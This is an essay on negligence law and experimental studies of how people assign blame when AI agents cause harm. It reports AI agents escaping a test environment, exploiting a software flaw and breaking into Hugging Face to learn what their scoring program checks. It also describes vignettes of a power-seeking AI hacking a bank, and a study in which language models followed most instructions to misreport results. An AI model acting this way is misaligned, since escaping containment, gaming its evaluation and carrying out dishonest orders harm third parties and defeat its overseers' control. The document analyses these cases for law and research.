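At the first point, a judge decides whether there was a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard knocked down a passenger's package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to someone in her position. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the public at large and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the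 question of duty, but most states have kept it.

At the second point, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless, and most courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Suppose two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same risks, though the driver who killed the teenagers owes far more in damages.

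At the third point, a jury decides whether the injury was close enough to the carelessness. A common test is whether it was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". An unexpected sequence of events can still defeat a claim, but some courts have found harm foreseeable even when the sequence was very strange. In one case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

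Gabriel Weil, who writes on AI liability, would apply the same approach to AI at this third point. As Abungu reports, Weil thinks developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. He accepts that this is harder for complex alignment failures, in which a system pursues something its makers did not want, because these are very uncertain in advance. Maarten Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion about negligence as a whole. He thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm, so the law needs targeted adjustments but not a new system.

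Abungu agrees with both but would make the main change at the first point. Under this proposal, a judge would treat injuries from the misalignment, malfunction or misuse of autonomous agents as a foreseeable category of harm. A developer could then no longer end a case early by showing that the particular accident was strange, but it could still argue before a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the injury was too remote. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, which the law protects against more strongly than financial loss, so it would not directly help Hugging Face.

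### How broad a category can be

Foreseeability cannot limit liability if the category of harm is so broad that it excludes nothing. If liability only requires a developer to foresee that an agent might do something harmful, the developer will be liable for every harm its agents cause. This is a practical concern for software agents because so much depends on computers. California's complaint alleges that a future loss of control could endanger anything that depends on a computer or the internet, and if that is right, nearly everyone is a foreseeable victim.

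Suppose the attack had put Hugging Face out of service for a day, a hospital's scheduling software depended on a model stored there, and a patient died because an operation started late. OpenAI might well have foreseen that its agents would damage other people's computers, but it is less clear that it should have foreseen a patient's death. Abungu would leave this question to a jury, which keeps liability within limits but makes those limits hard to predict. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu also cites, warn that judges could reach quite different conclusions about the same accident.

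The actual attack is an easier case. A useful description for judging whether it was foreseeable is "agents that are good at hacking will get out of the test and break into somebody else's computers". "An agent will do something unexpected" is too broad. "Agents will break into Hugging Face to learn about a check that their own scoring program does not make" is so narrow that nobody could have foreseen it, and hardly any accident would be foreseeable by that standard. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal system by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The staff had repaired that flaw, but agents that had found one might well find another.

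The number of agents strengthens this argument. An agent that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out is very unlikely to escape. But if OpenAI launches 10,000 of them and each has that chance independently, the probability that at least one will escape is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance for each agent, the probability that at least one escapes is about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and one that got out could tell the rest how to escape. OpenAI could have known that an escape was likely, even though it could not have predicted which agent would escape or how.

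OpenAI's best defense is that the people who resumed the tests did not have all this information. Courts judge carelessness by what a defendant knew or should have known at the time, and a pattern in the warnings is easy to see in hindsight. But the law often treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Otherwise, a company could make harm less foreseeable by keeping its on-call staff from talking to its managers.

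Hugging Face may never sue, and a judge may decide much of California's case without a jury. But in an ordinary negligence claim, jurors would decide whether OpenAI had been careless and whether the attack was too remote a result of that carelessness. The outcome would then depend largely on how ordinary people assign blame when a machine has chosen the means.

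## How people assign blame along a chain: experiments

Psychologists study how ordinary people assign blame by giving them short invented stories, called vignettes, and asking who caused the harm and who deserves blame. They can change one detail at a time, such as what a person intended or how many events followed the act, and compare the answers. A single verdict, like the one against Tesla, does not allow this comparison.

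### Hired attackers and an empty email

Much of this research concerns chains that contain only people. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, told ninety people in Britain about Adam, who hires Ben to attack a woman. Ben does so, and she dies. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated Ben at 90 for causal responsibility and Adam at 75. They also blamed Ben more, by 91 to 83, and thought he deserved a harsher punishment. Being a step further from the death reduced Adam's ratings a little, but participants still held him largely responsible.

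A second experiment, with 99 people, made the chain longer. In one version, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later causes her to fall down stairs and die. Participants rated both men as less causally responsible than when the attack killed her directly, and no longer rated Ben reliably higher than Adam. Blame did not fall reliably for either man. However, participants also thought the death was harder to foresee in the longer version, so the lower causal ratings may be due to the extra event, the lower foreseeability, or both.

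In the third experiment, Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to rough her up. When Adam wanted her dead, participants rated him at 89 and Ben at 92, a difference that could be due to chance. When he wanted only a beating, the ratings were 80 and 95. Adam was equally far from the death in both versions, so the change came from his intention. This fits the old maxim that no harm is too remote if the actor intended it. Whether Ben meant to kill her had no reliable effect on the gap between the two men's ratings.

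In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) studied intention and foreseeability in sequences of events with bad outcomes. People rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. They also tended to give later events higher ratings than earlier ones.

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments, with 1,302 people, on how much the length of a causal chain matters by itself. People were more lenient when the chain was longer or the links between events were weaker, mainly because the outcome then seemed less foreseeable. But the effect was small once the experimenters had controlled for other differences between the stories that had confounded earlier results. In *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, Engelmann (2022) explains that putting a chain between an act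 and a harm can make the connection look weaker, so that the person seems less able to foresee the harm. People seem to treat an extra step as an extra chance for the harm not to happen, much as ten steps that each succeed nine times in ten will probably not all succeed. This would explain why distance matters less to them when every link looks strong.

Breaking a rule can also outweigh a person's position in the chain. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) described two employees, Alice and Zoe, who use their company's central computer. Neither knows that when two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address. When the women logged in at the same moment, 81.5 per cent of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 44 per cent named only the later one and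 40 per cent named both.

Reuter and colleagues then added a company policy that let only Alice log in during the morning, so that Zoe would be free to answer the telephone. Zoe broke the policy by logging in at nine, and Alice followed at half past. This time 63 per cent named Zoe alone and only 15 per cent named Alice, although Alice logged in later and the policy had nothing to do with emails. Perhaps people wanted to blame Zoe and so exaggerated her causal role. Or perhaps breaking a rule looks unusual, and people pick out unusual events as causes, as Hart and Honoré thought.

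In another version, nobody broke a rule, the women logged in together, and the computer deleted important customer emails. Forty-three per cent of participants said that neither woman had caused the deletion, compared with 11 per cent who said so about the harmless empty email. The women did the same thing in both versions, so the causal facts cannot explain the difference. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to hold someone responsible for a bad result that they neither intended nor foresaw. If so, when participants in such experiments say who "caused" a harm, they are partly judging who is responsible for it.

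### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on the difference between setting a goal and choosing the means. Fifty people took part in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others, all recruited online in Britain and the United States. In most of the stories participants read, a man uses a powerful AI system, which hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the resulting losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

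The table gives the average causal ratings from four of the experiments. The third experiment needs a separate table because it swapped Henry's role with the AI's.

| Experiment | What happened | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 42.2 | 80.4 | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Henry ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Henry asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | Not mentioned |
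| 2 | The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | Not mentioned |
| 4 | Henry ordered the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Henry asked for money, and the developer had tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Henry ordered the hacking, and the AI had two components | 88.7 | 51.8 and 56.7 | Not mentioned |
| 5 | Henry asked for money, and the AI had two components | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | Not mentioned |

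In the second experiment, Henry's rating fell by 31 points when he asked the AI to "generate money quickly" without telling it to break into the bank. Blame followed the same pattern, falling from 87 to 50 for Henry and rising from 47 to 74 for the AI. Henry was equally far from the crime in both versions, since he gave one instruction and the AI did the rest. The wording may have enlarged the difference, because the version in which he orders the crime calls him "a malicious user".

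In the last version of this experiment, Henry tells the AI that he has promising political projects and wants to fund a campaign, but he doesn't ask it to do anything. The AI then begins to seek power, infers that money would increase its influence, and hacks the bank. Ratings of both the AI and Henry barely changed.

Carro and Lagnado explain the results of the second experiment largely by autonomy, but if people excused Henry in proportion to the AI's autonomy, his rating should have fallen again. A simpler explanation may be that participants looked for whoever chose the crime, which was the AI in both versions. This doesn't explain why a man who only talked about his plans received an average rating of 48. Some participants may have thought he was hinting. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the average includes both people who thought Henry had done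 almost nothing and people who thought he was largely the cause.

### When the AI gives the orders

The third experiment reversed the roles. In one version, a rogue AI tells Henry to make money by hacking the bank, and he does it. In the other, it tells him only to make money, and he decides on his own to hack the bank. The next table compares the causal ratings from this experiment with those from the second.

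| What the party did | If it was Henry | If it was the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chose hacking and did it | 92.7 | 79.5 |

Participants rated Henry 13 to 26 points higher than the AI for the same conduct. When one ordered the crime and the other obeyed, participants rated Henry higher whether he gave the order or carried it out, so his position in the chain hardly mattered. When one asked only for money, participants gave the higher rating to whichever one chose to hack the bank.

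A person who hires an attacker can't count on obedience, but a user may see an AI as a tool that does what it is told. That would explain why Adam was rated below Ben but Henry was rated above the AI that obeyed him. It also fits an idea Carro and Lagnado discuss, that people see a reliable intermediate step as a mechanism that passes on the influence of whoever started it. A spring gun is the clearest example.

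The reversed story is odd, however, because the AI turns out to want the money for its own political campaign. Some participants may have thought that any sensible adult would ignore such a request from a chatbot. A story in which the AI deceives or threatens someone might bring its ratings closer to a human instigator's.

### A careless developer

The developer of an AI system is usually further from the harm than the user, at least in time. In the version of the fourth experiment where Henry ordered the crime, the developer had found in tests that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, but had released it anyway to beat competitors. Despite this distance, participants rated the developer at 78 for causation, not reliably below Henry. They blamed Henry more than the developer (88 to 78), but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm (81 to 71).

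In the scenario where Henry asked only for money, the developer had failed to carry out adequate safety tests. The developer received the highest average rating for causation, 82, though this was not reliably higher than the AI's 73. It also received significantly more blame than the AI, 82 to 68, while Henry received only 36. So participants considered the AI an important cause but did not excuse the people who made it. Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the responsibility gap. The survey does show that people can find someone to blame, but it cannot refute Matthias and Sparrow's argument that nobody would *fairly* deserve that blame.

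Both stories also describe a developer at fault. Reuter and colleagues' results suggest that anyone who broke a rule would get a high rating, however far they were from the harm. To find out whether people hold developers responsible just for being developers, researchers would have to use a story in which the developer ran every reasonable test and the AI still hacked the bank. This is also the case that worries Matthias most.

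Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the developer lowered the ratings of Henry, the user who asked only for money. They compare his 38 with the 51 he received in the second experiment. But the story in the second experiment also included his political campaign, and the story with the developer did not. Henry received 42 in the first experiment, where the story also left out the campaign. His rating with the developer was only four points lower than that, a difference that could easily be chance.

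### One AI or two components

The fifth experiment comes closest to testing whether the number of steps matters. Participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the operation, and an "agentic tool", which retrieved the passwords and transferred the money. This divided one step, "the AI hacked the bank", into two, but the events were otherwise essentially the same as before.

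The extra step made little difference when Henry had ordered the crime, and his rating of 89 was if anything slightly higher than before. When he had asked only for money, his causal rating fell from 51 in the second experiment to 25, and his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. The extra step existed only in the description, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary people reliably recognize causes.

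The political campaign also complicates this comparison, because the story with two components did not mention it. The 42 from the first experiment is a better baseline, and using it reduces the published drop to 17 points. That is about three times its standard error, so the effect is probably real.

Participants did not think Henry's request was less necessary when the AI was split into two parts. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood of the losses without him at 41 on average when the AI was a single component and at 31 when it had two parts. By the but-for test, he was therefore at least as much a cause in the two-part version. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread causal responsibility over however many components they hear about, although the instructions did not require the ratings to add up to 100. Alternatively, describing one part of the AI as directing another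 may have made the AI's independence more vivid.

Participants also rated the tool higher than the language model, by 78 to 69, when Henry had asked only for money. The language model had chosen the crime and the tool had carried it out, so being closer to the harm seems to have mattered more here than choosing the crime. When both parties are people or both are software, the one that acts last tends to be rated higher.

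A lawyer defending a user like Henry would therefore have reason to describe the AI's components one by one, while the bank's lawyer would have reason to call the AI a single product. OpenAI could try a similar defense by describing how its agents handed work to one another before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI is a developer as well as a user, and none of the five experiments included both a developer and an AI made up of several parts.

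### Cars, robots and bail

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame the human or the machine more. In their survey of this research, Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of automated vehicles, by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), in which people blamed the system more than the human. The Florida jury instead gave McGee a larger share of the blame than Tesla, perhaps because he was so obviously careless.

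Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in a story about farming. In a mental-health setting, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found roughly equal ratings for people and AI. Participants in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) also assigned similar blame to humans and AI for advice and decisions about bail, and thought that both should be liable to a similar degree.

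The results probably differ partly because the machines in the stories did different things. A car that fails to brake has made a mistake its passengers trusted it not to make, whereas a farm robot may look more like equipment. Minjoo Joo (2024) found that people who attribute more of a mind to an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. If so, the results could change as AI systems become more capable and people see them differently.

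### Cheating through a machine

All these participants judged somebody else's conduct. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people themselves behave when they can act dishonestly through a machine. In their basic experiment, 597 people reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a 6 would earn 60.

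One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others left the reporting to a machine that they instructed in different ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
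| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the last three groups, people all reported through the same machine, so the number of steps cannot explain why honesty fell from 75 to 15 per cent. Köbis and colleagues attribute the fall to vaguer instructions. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Because the three groups had different options, "honest" meant something slightly different in each, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported instead.

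The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to explain, and the researchers had not predicted it. Writing an explicit rule to lie is no vaguer than lying directly, so merely handing the act to a machine may make lying easier. But writing a rule for every possible roll is also a different task from reporting a roll just seen, and people may feel less tempted, or more watched, when they do the reporting themselves.

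In a second experiment, with 801 people, those assigned to one of the three machine methods could report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the machine, and their honesty differed between the methods in almost the same way as in the first experiment.

Instructing a machine rather than a person did not in itself make people cheat more. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those meant for people and those meant for AI models. In another task, participants had to declare income, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Those who instructed a machine meant it to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for those who instructed a person.

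The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's message reduced the models' compliance the most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by the end of 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current systems behave.

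These refusals matter when a causal chain runs through people. A clerk or soldier may refuse a dishonest order, which makes the harm less likely. Replacing that person with an obedient machine keeps the number of steps the same but makes the order more likely to be carried out, which is a good reason to hold the person who gives it *more* responsible.

Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the means to the machine, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Henry much less when he did the same. If courts assigned blame as Carro and Lagnado's participants did, they would be most lenient towards the kind of instruction that people find most convenient for cheating.

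The comparison isn't exact, because Henry seems to have had no idea that the AI would hack a bank. People who chose training data for the die task probably knew what they were doing, since a separate group could usually predict what a machine would report after training on each set. Participants might have been much harsher on Henry if he had guessed what the AI would do and been careful not to ask. Criminal courts treat some deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, and it would be useful to know whether ordinary people judge someone who instructs an AI the same way.

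### Whether courts should follow these intuitions

When judges appeal to common sense about causation, it is supposed to be the common sense of ordinary people. According to Summers, Lord Wright held in 1942 that a court should understand causation as "the man in the street" does, not as a scientist or philosopher would. Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary language, but Summers proposes to use experiments to find out what ordinary people think, and then to check whether decided cases follow the same principles. If they do, lawyers could predict decisions better and judges could state their reasons more openly.

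There is also a practical argument for this, because jurors bring their intuitions into court whatever legal scholars think of them, and a rule that most people find unfair may be hard to apply. But knowing how people assign blame does not settle how they should. In the email experiment, a policy about answering telephones changed who participants said had "caused" a harmless email. Courts usually resist that kind of reasoning. For example, a careful driver who hits a child running into the road is not normally liable for the injury just because the driver's licence expired the day before.

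The effect of dividing the AI into components is an even worse guide. If judges adopted it as a rule, a company could reduce a careless customer's responsibility, and perhaps its own, by building its product in more parts or merely describing it that way. People's tendency to judge someone more harshly for intending a harm is easier to defend, because there are good reasons for it that do not depend on how the events are described.

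How far the results apply outside the experiments is also uncertain. Carro and Lagnado used one crime at one bank and recruited only people whose first language was English. Cheung and colleagues' participants were all British. People in countries with other legal traditions, or other attitudes to machines, might answer differently. The vignettes also present as fact things that real courts struggle to establish, such as that the AI "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer on its blog, no outsider has been able to confirm that the agent made the decision autonomously.

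Jurors, unlike these participants, hear days of evidence, receive instructions on the law and have to persuade one another. They may also have to make their percentages add up to 100, and they cannot order an AI to pay. In the version of the bank story with too little testing, participants gave 82 points of blame to the developer, 68 to the AI and 36 to Henry. A court could ignore the AI's points, or add them to the developer's because the developer built the AI. Participants were not asked which they would prefer. If the court then divided the damages in proportion to the points, the developer would owe 69 per cent in the first case and 81 per cent in the second.
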